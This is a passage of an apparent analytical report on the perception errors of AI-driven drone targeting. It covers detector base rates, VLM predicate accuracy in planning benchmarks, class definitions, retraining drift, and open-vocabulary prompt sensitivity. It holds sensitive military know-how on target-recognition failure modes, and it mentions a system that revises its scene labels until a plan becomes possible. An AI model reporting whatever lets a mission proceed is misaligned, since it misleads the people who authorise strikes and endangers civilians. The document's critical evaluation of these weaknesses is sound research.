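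| 2% of objects, in every look | 33% | 33% |

Real detectors presumably lie between the two rows, with some flicker and some persistent errors. To find out where, testers have to follow individual objects through a video and record how long each error lasts, because a test set of unrelated still images does not contain that information. Designers could then use it to extend the Markov chain, for instance by drawing the label once per object instead of once per look.

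The 33% also depends on the detector's mistakes about different objects being unrelated. Badithela and colleagues mention that sun angle can make a perception system perform very differently in seemingly similar scenes. If a low sun caused all the mistakes and occurred on 2% of flights, only 2% of flights would have a false trigger, but on those flights the detector would mislabel all 20 objects. The average number of mislabelled objects per flight is 0.4 either way. A commander might reasonably regard these as very different risks but could not tell from the average which one a detector poses.

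### Few targets among many vehicles

The method calculates the probability that the system carries out its mission as written, once for the case where there is a pedestrian and once for the case where there is none. Badithela and colleagues note that someone who also knows how likely each case is can combine the two results into a single probability for the system. For an armed drone, how likely each case is can matter more than the detector's error rates.

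Suppose a drone sees all 5 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles in an area. Its detector should report "vehicle" only for military trucks, but it reports it for 90% of the trucks and 3% of the civilian vehicles. On average, it will report 4.5 trucks correctly and 6 civilian vehicles falsely. Its precision is 4.5/10.5, or about 43%, so more than half of its detections are civilian vehicles.

On a test set with equal numbers of trucks and civilian vehicles, the same detector would have a precision of 97%. Both figures are correct, but for different mixes of vehicles. Reaching 95% precision in this area would require reducing the false positive rate on civilian vehicles from 3% to about 0.12%. Precision also falls during the mission if the trucks drive off or the drone destroys them while the civilian traffic stays. Once the last truck has gone, every further detection is false, even though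 the network and threshold have not changed.

A detector's documentation should therefore state, alongside any precision figure, how common the targets were in the test images. Operators who can estimate the traffic in an area can recalculate precision from the two underlying rates, as above. However, they will often know the traffic only roughly, and those who send a drone to search for trucks do not yet know how many there are.

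### Many predicates at once

The example mission has only two learned predicates. Other tasks require dozens of facts to be read from camera images, and recent experiments with household robots and toy blocks measure how a plan is affected when some of those readings are wrong. Most of the readings concern an object's position or condition, so the experiments are more useful for understanding how errors accumulate than for judging how well a detector recognises trucks.

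*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a VLM under the same conditions. In the first, a conventional symbolic planner computes the plan and the VLM only supplies truth values. Each action has preconditions and expected effects. To open a window, for example, the robot must be within reach of it and the window must be closed. Before and after every action, the software turns each predicate into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and sends it to the VLM with the current image. If an answer differs from the expected value, the software queries the VLM about the whole scene again and the planner makes a new plan. In the second, the VLM chooses the actions itself from the image and the goal, without a symbolic planner.

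The tasks came from two simulated settings, with 75 in each, divided evenly into simple, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the system has to rearrange coloured blocks into given stacks, and the camera sees everything. In the household tasks a robot sets tables, opens windows and so on, and much of the home is out of view at any moment. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full comparison on the best five: two from the InternVL family, two from Qwen-VL, and Gemma-3 27B. Averaged over these models and four variants of each approach, the shares of tasks solved were:

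| | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner, VLM supplies the predicates | 46% | 5% |
| VLM plans directly | 9% | 34% |

The symbolic planner was the same in both settings, so its drop from 46% to 5% must come from the tasks and the truth values it received. Predicate accuracy, the share of yes-or-no questions that the VLM answered correctly, differs greatly between the settings. These are the results on the hard tasks for five of the models, including one that was not in the final selection. The Blocksworld figures come from a variant in which one action in ten fails at random.

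| Model | Blocksworld: predicate accuracy | Blocksworld: tasks solved | Household: predicate accuracy | Household: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98% | 68% | 46% | 0% |
| InternVL3 78B | 98% | 76% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 97% | 8% | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 24B | 95% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92% | 0% | 75% | 8% |

InternVL3.5 38B is one of the best models in the table on blocks, but in the household its answers are less accurate than random guessing. Part of this may be due to the procedure, since a stuck planner can keep repeating a question that the model misjudges. Testing the model only on blocks would not have revealed the problem. The ranking of the models also changes, with Mistral-Small fourth of the five on blocks and first in the household.

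Small differences in accuracy have large effects. In Blocksworld, a model with 98% accuracy solved 68% of the hard tasks and one with 97% solved 8%. These figures are imprecise because each success rate comes from only 25 tasks and the accuracies are rounded, but the pattern is consistent with errors compounding over an episode. Merler and colleagues report that an episode can require up to 120 predicate predictions. If all 120 had to be right and errors were independent, 98% accuracy would give a success rate of only 9%. The two InternVL models did far better than that, probably because some episodes need fewer predictions, some wrong values do not affect the plan, and the planner sometimes has a chance to correct itself. The calculation is therefore too pessimistic here, but in the household tasks even 83% accuracy was not enough to solve any hard task.

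Accuracy also varies between predicates, which an average over them would not show. On the simple household tasks, Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right 95% of the time about whether the robot was holding something, 60% about whether something was open, and 35% about whether something was within reach. GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model in the test, was right 86%, 59% and 49% of the time, respectively.

### What a wrong truth value does to a plan

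Merler and colleagues also examined individual failures of the symbolic approach and traced most of them to wrong answers about preconditions. Wrongly judging a precondition unmet has different consequences from wrongly judging it met. In one case, the VLM wrongly judged that an orange block had another on top of it, so the planner ruled out a possible move, found no other way to the goal, and gave up. In another case, the VLM judged an open window to be closed, so the planner tried to open it. The attempt failed, and the VLM gave the same answer about the unchanged scene. Such errors can trap the planner in a loop. Reminding the VLM of its earlier answers hardly helped, which again suggests that the mistakes were lasting ones.

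In ViPlan, the simulator does not execute an action whose preconditions are false. It leaves the scene unchanged and notifies the planner, so a false "yes" wastes a step and, at worst, leaves the task unsolved. An attack has no such check, so if the detector wrongly reports a truck, the weapon will still fire, and later observations cannot undo the strike. ViPlan's success rates measure how often a system reaches its goal, not how often it would have done harm along the way.

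When the VLM plans household tasks directly, its advantage probably comes from guessing sensible actions from the text description rather than from perceiving the scene better. Merler and colleagues tested this with InternVL3.5 38B by replacing every image with a blank one and leaving the text unchanged. The symbolic approach then solved no tasks in either setting, but the model planning directly still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same share as with real images. Guessing plausible actions without using the images would be no advantage for a drone.

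### Naming objects and judging relations

*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) measures separately how well VLMs name the objects in a scene and how well they judge the relations between them. The system first prompts the VLM to list the objects and give each a type from a fixed set. It then prompts the VLM for the predicates that hold, which can refer only to objects already listed. Both abilities are scored with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect.

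| Scene | Model | Objects (F1) | Predicates (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real blocks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Photographs of real blocks | Mistral Small | 0.958 | 0.883 |
| Simulated kitchen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 0.851 |
| Simulated kitchen | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.839 | 0.695 |
| Simulated kitchen | Mistral Small | 1.000 | 0.754 |

Naming objects was easier for the models than identifying relations between them in almost every setting. This is mildly encouraging for a predicate like "vehicle", which depends only on what an object is. However, the models chose from a short list of types, had three worked examples in the prompt, and did not have to tell a military truck from a similar civilian one at long range. A mission that used a relational predicate, such as "vehicle next to a building", would depend on the models' weaker ability to identify relations,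 and any mistake about the objects would also affect the result.

A small loss of accuracy in detecting predicates could cause many plans to fail. In one set of simulated block problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a predicate F1 of 0.981 and Mistral Small had 0.969, yet a planner using their output solved 96% and 32% of the problems, respectively. Mistral Small also made more mistakes in translating the written goal into symbols (scoring 0.890 against 0.964), so predicate errors don't explain the whole gap.

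Azirar and colleagues also ran their system on the ViPlan tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the simple, medium and hard Blocksworld tasks, and 92%, 88% and 40% of the household ones. When they ran ViPlan's symbolic method with the same model, it solved 44%, 48% and 0% of the household tasks. The household result in ViPlan is therefore no evidence that symbolic planning is unsuited to such tasks. The new system's higher scores do not show that VLMs can now read a household from images, because the system received the start and goal of each household task as text. Its planner could also test moves in a simulator before choosing one, but a drone over a real road has no simulator containing the true identity of the object below.

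The same experiments suggest that letting a system correct itself can make its description of the scene less accurate. ViLaIn, an earlier system that also turns images into planning problems, can retry when its planner finds no solution. With GPT-4 on photographs of blocks, two retries raised the share of problems solved from 36% to 40%, but the F1 of its predicates fell from 0.79 to 0.74. Azirar and colleagues found that retries also made the extracted goals worse. They attribute this to the system retrying without checking the scene again, which moves it towards a description that allows a plan rather than a more accurate one. A drone whose software revised its labels whenever the mission stalled could make the same error and report a "vehicle" that the mission required when there was none on the road.

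## Does a detector with a fixed list of classes keep the target class fixed?

There are good reasons to think that a closed-set detector, one with a fixed list of classes, keeps the target class fixed. The list cannot grow in the field, because an operator who wants the drone to look for "farm truck" has nowhere to enter the words. The detector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same during a flight, so a given image gets the same labels every time. Because the list is finite, testers can measure the detector's performance on every class before anyone approves a mission.

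These properties fix which images count as "vehicle", but the people who approve a mission care about objects. One object o produces different images under different conditions c, such as the sensor, distance, angle, light and weather. Write x(o, c) for the image, θ for the network's weights, s for the score it gives to "vehicle" and t for the score threshold. The proposition comes out true of the object when

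s(x(o, c); θ) ≥ t.

Training determines θ, a designer picks t, and c depends on where and when the drone flies. The same truck can meet this condition at noon and fail it at dusk, even though the drone and its list of classes haven't changed.

The fixed list also restricts only the classes the detector can output, not the objects the drone may meet. In a confusion matrix, it fixes the columns but not the rows, which represent those objects. Testers can add rows for any unlisted objects they think of, such as tractors and combine harvesters, but they can't tell from the list when they have added enough.

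### What goes into "vehicle"

Developers often build a class by merging finer ones from existing datasets. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, did this to find out how well civilian detectors recognise military vehicles. Their "vehicle" had different contents in each dataset:

| Dataset | What counted as "vehicle" |
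|---|---|
| MS COCO (everyday photographs) | Bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses, trucks, trains, boats, aeroplanes |
| Objects365 (everyday photographs) | 26 classes, including ambulances, fire trucks, carriages, helicopters and hot-air balloons |
| VisDrone (drone footage of Chinese cities) | Cars, vans, trucks and buses, but nothing with two or three wheels |
| STORE (military test images) | Tanks, other armoured vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, civilian cars and vans |

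The merging made sense for their purpose because they needed one class that the civilian training data and military test data shared. They point out that a human operator would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat, and that they did not intend the models for operations. But an engineer who reused one of these networks would see only the word "vehicle" in its output, and would have to check the mapping to learn whether that class includes motorcycles.

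Annotators decide which borderline objects belong to a class. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, labelled both cars and pickup trucks as "small vehicles" in aerial photographs. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, prepared five datasets for infrared detection. They checked the labels by hand, added missing boxes, removed wrong ones, and masked out the parts of images that nobody could label reliably. Masking keeps bad labels out of training, but it also means the test score doesn't cover the parts where the boundary of "vehicle" is least clear.

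The original labels in one of those datasets tracked only one object per video, so Eker and colleagues used Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, to propose boxes for the vehicles and then corrected them by hand. Some of the labels that define this closed class therefore began as another model's output for a text prompt.

When real images are scarce, developers may also generate some. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes synthetic pictures of military vehicles made from written captions. The instructions for writing the captions list terrains, weather, degrees of image quality, and situations such as convoys and guard duty. Whoever writes such a list chooses the settings in which the network learns the class. More generally, the International Committee of the Red Cross writes in *Artificial intelligence and machine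 learning in armed conflict* that the data used to train machine learning systems "ultimately define the way they function".

The score threshold then determines which detections count as members of the class. Fang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 when using a detector to label synthetic images, and the best setting varied between datasets without a consistent pattern. Scores are also not comparable between networks. Fang and colleagues treated scores above 0.7 as reliable for two of their detectors but required 0.95 for the other two.

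Changing the sensor changes the image. An infrared camera records heat, so how a vehicle looks depends on its engine, its materials and the temperatures of the past few hours. Two identical trucks can look different if one has just arrived and the other has stood in the shade all morning.

### One label per object

Many classifiers give each object exactly one label from the list. They compute a raw score z for every class and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function:

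p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes j. Detectors normally add an option for "nothing of interest", so they can ignore an object that fits no class. But if a tractor resembles the training images of trucks more than it resembles empty road, most of the total goes to "vehicle". A high share means that "vehicle" beat the other options on the list, and "tractor" was never one of them.

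Listed classes that overlap compete in the same way. Suppose an ambulance gets raw scores of 2.0 for "vehicle", 1.6 for "ambulance" and 0 for "nothing". The shares are about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07, so with a threshold of 0.5 the drone receives "vehicle" but not "ambulance". The two shares can never both exceed 0.5, even though every ambulance is a vehicle.

Because the detector gives each object only one label, the mission's prohibition, G(ambulance → ¬engage), is weaker than a reader of the formula would expect. If an ambulance is alone on the road and the detector labels it "ambulance", then "vehicle" is false and the attack clause already forbids an attack. If the detector labels it "vehicle", then "ambulance" is false and the prohibition has no effect. The prohibition therefore matters only when something else in view makes "vehicle" true.

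Adding a name to the list can also shrink a class that nobody touched. If the detector in this example gains the class "van", with a raw score of 2.0 for the same ambulance, the share for "vehicle" falls from 0.55 to 0.36 and drops below the threshold. (In practice the developers would have to retrain the network to add the class, which would change the raw scores as well.)

Some detectors instead score each class independently between 0 and 1, so they could report both "ambulance" and "vehicle" for the same object. Whether they do depends on the training data. If annotators gave each box a single label, every box marked "ambulance" trained the network to give "vehicle" a low score. Objects365 has "Ambulance" as a separate class from "Van", "Truck" and "Heavy Truck", although many ambulances are vans or trucks.

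Designers can repair the overlap outside the network with a rule that a box labelled "ambulance" makes both propositions true, so the prohibition works as written whenever the network outputs that label. The rule doesn't help if the detector has no "ambulance" class. None of the MS COCO classes that Liezenga and colleagues counted as vehicles is an ambulance, so a detector trained on that list would have to label an ambulance as a car, a bus or a truck, or not report it. "Ambulance" would then be false on every flight, and every detector trace would satisfy the prohibition even though the clause never protected anyone.

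### The same class in a new place

Several recent experiments measure how well detectors find the class "vehicle" when conditions change but the class name stays the same. They report average precision (AP), which summarises precision over the whole range of recall as the confidence threshold falls. A perfect detector scores 100. Under AP50, a predicted box is correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union, is at least 0.50. A stricter version averages AP over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

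Fang and colleagues, some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, trained four detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah. Both sets had the same resolution, 12.5 centimetres per pixel, and the same single class. A detection counted as correct if its centre lay within 12 pixels, or 1.5 metres, of the vehicle's. The detectors scored an AP50 of 53.1 to 63.2 on the Utah photographs. Each design scored at least 25.7 points higher when trained on Utah images. The Utah photographs contain many off-road vehicles on sand and rock, while most of the New Zealand ones show town traffic on ordinary roads.

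It was also hard to predict which training data would transfer best. When Fang and colleagues trained on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images, instead of the New Zealand set, YOLOv8's score in Utah rose from 62.9 to 71.4, but the older YOLOv5's fell from 63.2 to 57.6.

Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran a similar test in infrared. They trained a detector with a single class, "vehicle", on three datasets and scored it with the stricter measure. It scored 63.3 on new images from those datasets, 50.8 on Kust4K, which has similar viewpoints, and 25.6 on VTUAV, which drones filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

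They then added ordinary photographs from the new places, converted to greyscale, to the training data. These photographs contained no heat information, but adding them was enough to raise the scores to 59.3 and 33.7. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from unfamiliar viewpoints, object sizes and backgrounds, and only part of it from the infrared appearance of the vehicles.

Of these tests, the closest to a weapon's task is by Liezenga and colleagues, who work at European research institutes and arms companies. They ran eight families of detectors, seven of them closed-set, on the STORE images, which are not public and so cannot have been in any model's training data. The 3,316 test frames came from 80 videos and showed snow in Norway, some rain in France, and trees hiding some of the objects. No detector reached an AP50 of 30, averaged over the classes "vehicle" and "person".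 For small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 on the stricter measure.

These results don't isolate the effect of weather or terrain, because all the aerial footage came from the French site and all the ground footage from the Norwegian one. The scores may also understate how well the detector would work in a mission. Some detections scored lower because the annotators' box included a tank's gun barrel and the detector's box did not, although the predicate "vehicle" would have been correctly true. Even so, Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military target recognition still needs training on military images.

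They also found that larger models generally did better. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that a drone's model must be small enough to run on board if it has to work without a radio link, which can be jammed. The network on the drone may therefore be weaker than the best one in a published comparison.

Such tests remain uncommon in some neighbouring fields. *SULAND v2* (2026), on finding landmines from drones and ground robots, notes that few studies have tested detectors under an explicit change of conditions, although detectors may fail on new soil, in new light or with a new type of mine.

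Precision and recall at a chosen threshold show whether the class has grown or shrunk, which a fall in AP does not. After Fang and colleagues adapted YOLOv8 to Utah, its precision there was 70.0% and its recall 76.3%, at a threshold they picked to suit the Utah test images. About three in ten of its detections matched no labelled vehicle, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. The set of things it counted as a "small vehicle" had therefore lost some vehicles and gained some things that were not vehicles.

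### When appearance and class come apart

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage to mislead observers about what an object is. If a detector reports a decoy as a tank, the decoy is in the extension of "tank" although it is not in the target class. A camouflaged truck is in the target class, but the detector may miss it, which would leave it outside the extension. The legal scholar Joshua Hughes, in a chapter on deep learning for target recognition, notes that camouflage is a lawful ruse. Designers of a detector for military targets should therefore expect objects whose owners have deliberately changed their appearance, which designers of household robots rarely have to consider.

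The class a detector picks out can differ from the intended target class even when nobody is trying to deceive it. A network learns whatever visual cues best predict the labels in its training images. If most of the military trucks in those images have canvas covers and most civilian trucks do not, the cover may become a proxy feature, a cue that stands in for the property that makes the truck a lawful target. The detector will then do well on similar images but report a farmer's covered trailer as a military truck. Hughes warns that such systems can appear to function as intended when they do not.

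Battlefield footage gives only weak evidence about whether the target class stays fixed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A classification error could explain the swerve, but so could a fault in tracking or steering. The institute adds that the available footage did not show Lancets going after camouflaged targets, and that Western experts doubted the drone's ability to recognise objects reliably.

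### Drones with a class list

Both sides in the war in Ukraine now use drones with AI on board (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). Some reportedly recognise a set number of object types. The Decoder reports that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, recognises 64 types of military object and that the company was testing the drone's autonomous mode on a "small scale". *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* (Shephard Media) reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry approved the Scout for combat and stated that its software detects targets even under camouflage. *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that a module from another Ukrainian firm, ZIR System, recognises seven types of target, though its developers were still working on accuracy at the time.

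These are statements by makers and officials, not test results. The number of types is only the length of the list. It doesn't show what the detector puts under each name, or how often it assigns one of the 64 names to something not on the list.

Avengers is a platform that analyses drone video for human users. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that, by the ministry's 2025 figures, Avengers could find roughly 70% of the enemy equipment in drone footage and took 2.2 seconds to detect a single object. The 70% is a form of recall, so it does not measure how many false reports the system makes, and false reports could make an armed drone violate its attack clause.

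In August 2026 a Russian drone reportedly chose its own target and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage, unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Readable software can give investigators a detector's class names and threshold. They would also need to recover the trained weights and run them on many test images to find out which objects the detector would have reported.

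### Retraining under the same name

During training, software passes a labelled image through the network, compares the output with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network uses the same weights for all images, so a correction made for one kind of image can change the scores of others. Developers who add pictures of snow-covered trucks may raise a tractor's "vehicle" score from 0.47 to 0.56, even if none of the added pictures shows a tractor. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now classifies the tractor as a "vehicle", although the class name, the formula, the automaton and the proof about the controller have not changed.

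Two studies measured detectors before and after such a change. Liezenga and colleagues trained finished detectors further on VisDrone. Eker and colleagues retrained their infrared detector with extra images from the new places, either real infrared images or synthetic ones that image generators made from colour photographs. One generator sometimes moved the vehicles but not their boxes, so some labels were wrong. The table gives Liezenga and colleagues' results in AP50 and Eker and colleagues' on the stricter measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

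| Detector | Added training images | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | VisDrone | STORE, from the air | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| YOLO11 | VisDrone | STORE, from the ground | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| RT-DETR | VisDrone | STORE, from the air | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| RT-DETR | VisDrone | STORE, from the ground | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| Infrared detector | Real infrared | Familiar datasets | 63.3 | 63.8 |
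| Infrared detector | Real infrared | Kust4K | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Infrared detector | Real infrared | VTUAV | 25.6 | 52.3 |
| Infrared detector | Synthetic, with shifted vehicles | Familiar datasets | 63.3 | 62.9 or higher |
| Infrared detector | Synthetic, with shifted vehicles | Kust4K | 50.8 | 46.3 |
| Infrared detector | Synthetic, with shifted vehicles | VTUAV | 25.6 | 21.1 |

In the first four rows, the same update improves a detector's performance from one viewpoint and worsens it from another. Part of the change may come from a narrower definition of "vehicle", because the VisDrone class excludes the bicycles, boats and aeroplanes that the original detectors counted as vehicles.

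The infrared rows are more worrying for anyone who relies on a standard test set. Updating the detector with real images from the new places doubled its score on VTUAV, and updating it with the faulty synthetic images lowered that score by almost a fifth. On the familiar datasets, neither update moved the score by more than half a point, so a tester with only those datasets could hardly have distinguished between the good update, the bad update and no update.

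Militaries have reasons to retrain their models often. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports growing interest in letting drones learn from the battlefield in real time, as forces try to adapt to new threats. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry adds new data to its training collections every day. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, describes an American company's plan to train models on half a million hours of footage from the war.

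A detector's target class can change greatly between versions even if its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose that the old and new versions each classify 950 of 1,000 test vehicles correctly as military or civilian. If they make their 50 mistakes on different vehicles, they disagree about 100 of the 1,000. Accuracy is still 95%, but a weapon using the new version may attack civilian vehicles that it would have left alone with the old one.

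## What changes when the target class is a phrase given to an open-vocabulary detector?

An operator can give an open-vocabulary detector a new target class by typing a phrase, without retraining the detector. What counts as a target changes with the wording of the phrase, and for some detectors it also changes with the other phrases on the list.

The detector matches words to parts of an image. A text encoder, which is a network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), converts the prompt for each class c into a vector t_c. Other layers pick out regions of the image x that may contain an object and turn each region i into a vector h_i of the same length. Training on very large numbers of labelled and captioned images has adjusted these layers so that a picture of a truck and the word "truck" produce similar vectors. The detector then compares every region with every prompt. In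 its simplest form, the comparison is

score(i, c) = h_i(x) · t_c,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The software rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1 and applies the score threshold, as it would with a closed-set detector.

Detectors differ in when they bring the words and the image together. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, divide them into two families. Late-interaction detectors, such as OWL-ViT and its successor OWLv2, process the image without the words and compare the two only at the end, as in the formula above. Early-fusion detectors, such as Grounding DINO, mix the text into the visual features first. If Q is the whole vocabulary, their score is closer to

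score(i, c) = h_i(x, Q) · t_c.

The vector for a region now depends on every name in Q. Designers may accept this because early fusion is better at handling complex phrases that single out one object among several.

### Different words for the same thing

LexiDet-OVD, the benchmark by Thakur and Singhal, measures how much ordinary rewording changes detection accuracy. It uses 30 classes from COCO and 30 from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 finer classes. Each class has several equivalent prompts, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". The images, labels and detector stay the same while the wording changes. For each class, Thakur and Singhal subtracted the AP50 of the worst wording from that of the best, then averaged these gaps over each dataset's 30 classes.

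| Detector | COCO: mean AP50 | COCO: gap | LVIS: mean AP50 | LVIS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 23.4 | 51.6 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 19.8 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 71.6 | 5.1 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 75.8 | 6.6 | 49.7 | 13.0 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World-v2 have nearly the same average on COCO, but Grounding DINO is far more sensitive to wording. The averages also hide large differences between classes. For "car", the gap between wordings was 47.4 points with Grounding DINO, 15.4 with YOLO-World-v2 and 9.8 with OWLv2.

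The gap between the best and worst wordings grows with the number tried, so it overstates the effect of a typical change of wording. With only two wordings drawn at random for each class, Grounding DINO's gap was still 9.5 points on COCO and 16.8 on LVIS, which is large for a choice that an operator might make without thinking about it.

No prompt style works well with every detector. On COCO, OWL-ViT scored lowest with plurals, at 46.9, compared with 66.2 for templates like "a photo of a bicycle". On LVIS, Grounding DINO scored 35.5 with the template and 62.3 with the plain class name.

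AP50 summarises performance over a range of score thresholds, but a mission uses only one. In one test image, a person stands at a food truck, and OWL-ViT proposes the same box for the prompts "person" and "human". "Person" scores 0.199 and "human" scores 0.087, so at a threshold of 0.10 "person" is true and "human" is false. The clauses G(person → ¬engage) and G(human → ¬engage) differ formally only in the name of a symbol, but in that frame the first would forbid an attack and the second would not.

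Rewording the phrase can also make a detector report an object that isn't there. In a pilot on 100 COCO images, Thakur and Singhal prompted OWL-ViT only for classes absent from the image. In 176 of 2,799 image-class pairs, some wordings triggered a false report and others did not.

People also disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing. Two raters independently judged whether each of 313 prompts meant the same as its class, and they agreed no more often than chance would predict. After they settled their differences, 306 prompts remained. Restricting the COCO test to prompts that both raters had accepted from the start barely changed Grounding DINO's gap (22.4 points), but it cut OWL-ViT's from 19.8 to 7.7. Part of that drop must come from comparing fewer wordings. The prompts named everyday objects, and two officers could easily disagree more about whether "military truck" and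 "army lorry" cover the same things.

One remedy is to run several wordings and combine the results. A method that does this, favouring boxes that many wordings produce, raised Grounding DINO's average by 2.9 points on COCO and 5.0 on LVIS, but lowered OWLv2's by 2.4 points on LVIS. Each extra wording also needs another pass through the detector, which is a heavy computing load for a small drone.

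### Broader and narrower phrases

Thakur and Singhal scored broad terms such as "vehicle" separately. If the labels mark only bicycles, a detector that finds a bus for the prompt "vehicle" is marked wrong even though a bus is a vehicle. OWLv2, the detector whose scores varied least across equivalent wordings, fell from 78.7 to 29.9 on COCO when the prompts were broad terms and the labels still covered only the narrower class. This drop is weak evidence about the detector's quality, because the prompts covered more objects than the labels did.

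The running mission has the same mismatch. The people who approved it mean military trucks, but its prompt is "vehicle". Even a perfect open-vocabulary detector would report every tractor and family car on the road.

So the operator should type a narrower phrase, but detectors follow qualifying words less reliably than nouns. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) notes that detectors tend to overemphasise individual nouns and neglect terms for relations. *The Devil Is in the Fine-Grained Details* tested detectors on colour, pattern and material, and found that most of those that do well on standard benchmarks struggle with such details. "Truck beside the barn" may therefore match any truck in view, and "green truck" may match a white one.

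Detectors seem to have even more trouble with phrases about what an object lacks. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) compares 452 photographs with edited copies that remove an essential part of the object. None of the three open-vocabulary detectors tested gave a usable signal, at any threshold, that the part was missing. The test covered missing parts and not missing whole objects, but an operator who wanted to exclude tanks that had lost their turrets would need a detector that can recognize missing parts.

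A more precise phrase can make the mission easier for its approvers to understand without making the detector more selective. Only tests with near misses, such as white trucks for the prompt "green truck", would show whether the adjective has any effect.

### When nothing on the list is there

A loitering drone spends most of its time over ground that contains no target. Standard benchmarks rarely test detectors on such scenes, because nearly every benchmark image contains at least one of the listed classes.

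Ruis and colleagues tested it by prompting for one class at a time, including classes that annotators had confirmed were absent. In their best-known example, Grounding DINO reports a "tractor" with high confidence in a photograph of a golden retriever. A mid-sized version of LLMDet, another early-fusion detector, produced 2.4 false detections per image for each absent class at a threshold of 0.25.

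Raising the threshold removes correct reports along with false ones. Ruis and colleagues raised it until each detector made only one false report per twenty absent prompts. The average precision of the small version of LLMDet then fell from 46.4 to 14.0. The late-interaction detector OV-DINO scored lower on the ordinary benchmark but was much better at avoiding false reports without losing correct ones, and its average precision fell only from 34.9 to 31.6.

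Early fusion can cause false detections because it mixes the prompt's words into the image features. Through an operation called attention, each region takes in a weighted average of the word vectors. The weights always add up to 1, so a region takes in information from the prompt even when none of the words match it. If "tractor" is the only name in the prompt, a region showing a dog takes in information about tractors, and later layers may then classify it as a tractor. Adding "grass" to the prompt usually removes the error if there is grass in the picture, but adding another absent class does not.

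Which absent class the prompt names hardly seems to matter, since common and rare classes both averaged 2.3 false reports per class per image. False reports were somewhat more frequent in images with more medium-sized and large objects, which suggests that the detector finds an object and then gives it whatever name the prompt supplies. An empty road may therefore be less risky than a farmyard full of machinery, where the detector could label almost anything a "military truck".

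Ruis and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no training. They add meaningless tokens, called attention sinks, to the prompt and discard any detection that the network assigns to one of them. With this fix, the small LLMDet scored 32.6 at the same false-report rate, up from 14.0, and performed about as well as OV-DINO in this test. However, one false report per twenty prompts would still be far too high a rate for a detector that runs once a second.

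### Leaving a name out

Most real scenes contain some objects that are not on the prompt list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that an open-vocabulary detector becomes a closed-set one while it uses a finite list of prompts, and that it frequently misclassifies objects that are not on the list.

*The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaving class names off the list affects detection. They ran detectors on 5,000 COCO images, once with all 80 class names and once with eight names chosen regardless of what the image showed, and scored both runs on the same eight classes. In one image, the short list included "bowl" but not "vase", and a large version of Grounding DINO labelled the vase as a bowl with a score of 0.294. Over all the images, the model's AP50 fell 16.2 points, from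 72.0 to 55.8. With a single name on the list, the loss was 19.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues define a takeover as a report of a listed class that covers an object whose own name is not on the list. With eight names on the list, Grounding DINO-L had 52 takeovers per 100 unnamed objects. This count includes every report with a score above 0.05. A stricter threshold would remove some of them, but not all the scores were tiny, as the vase example shows.

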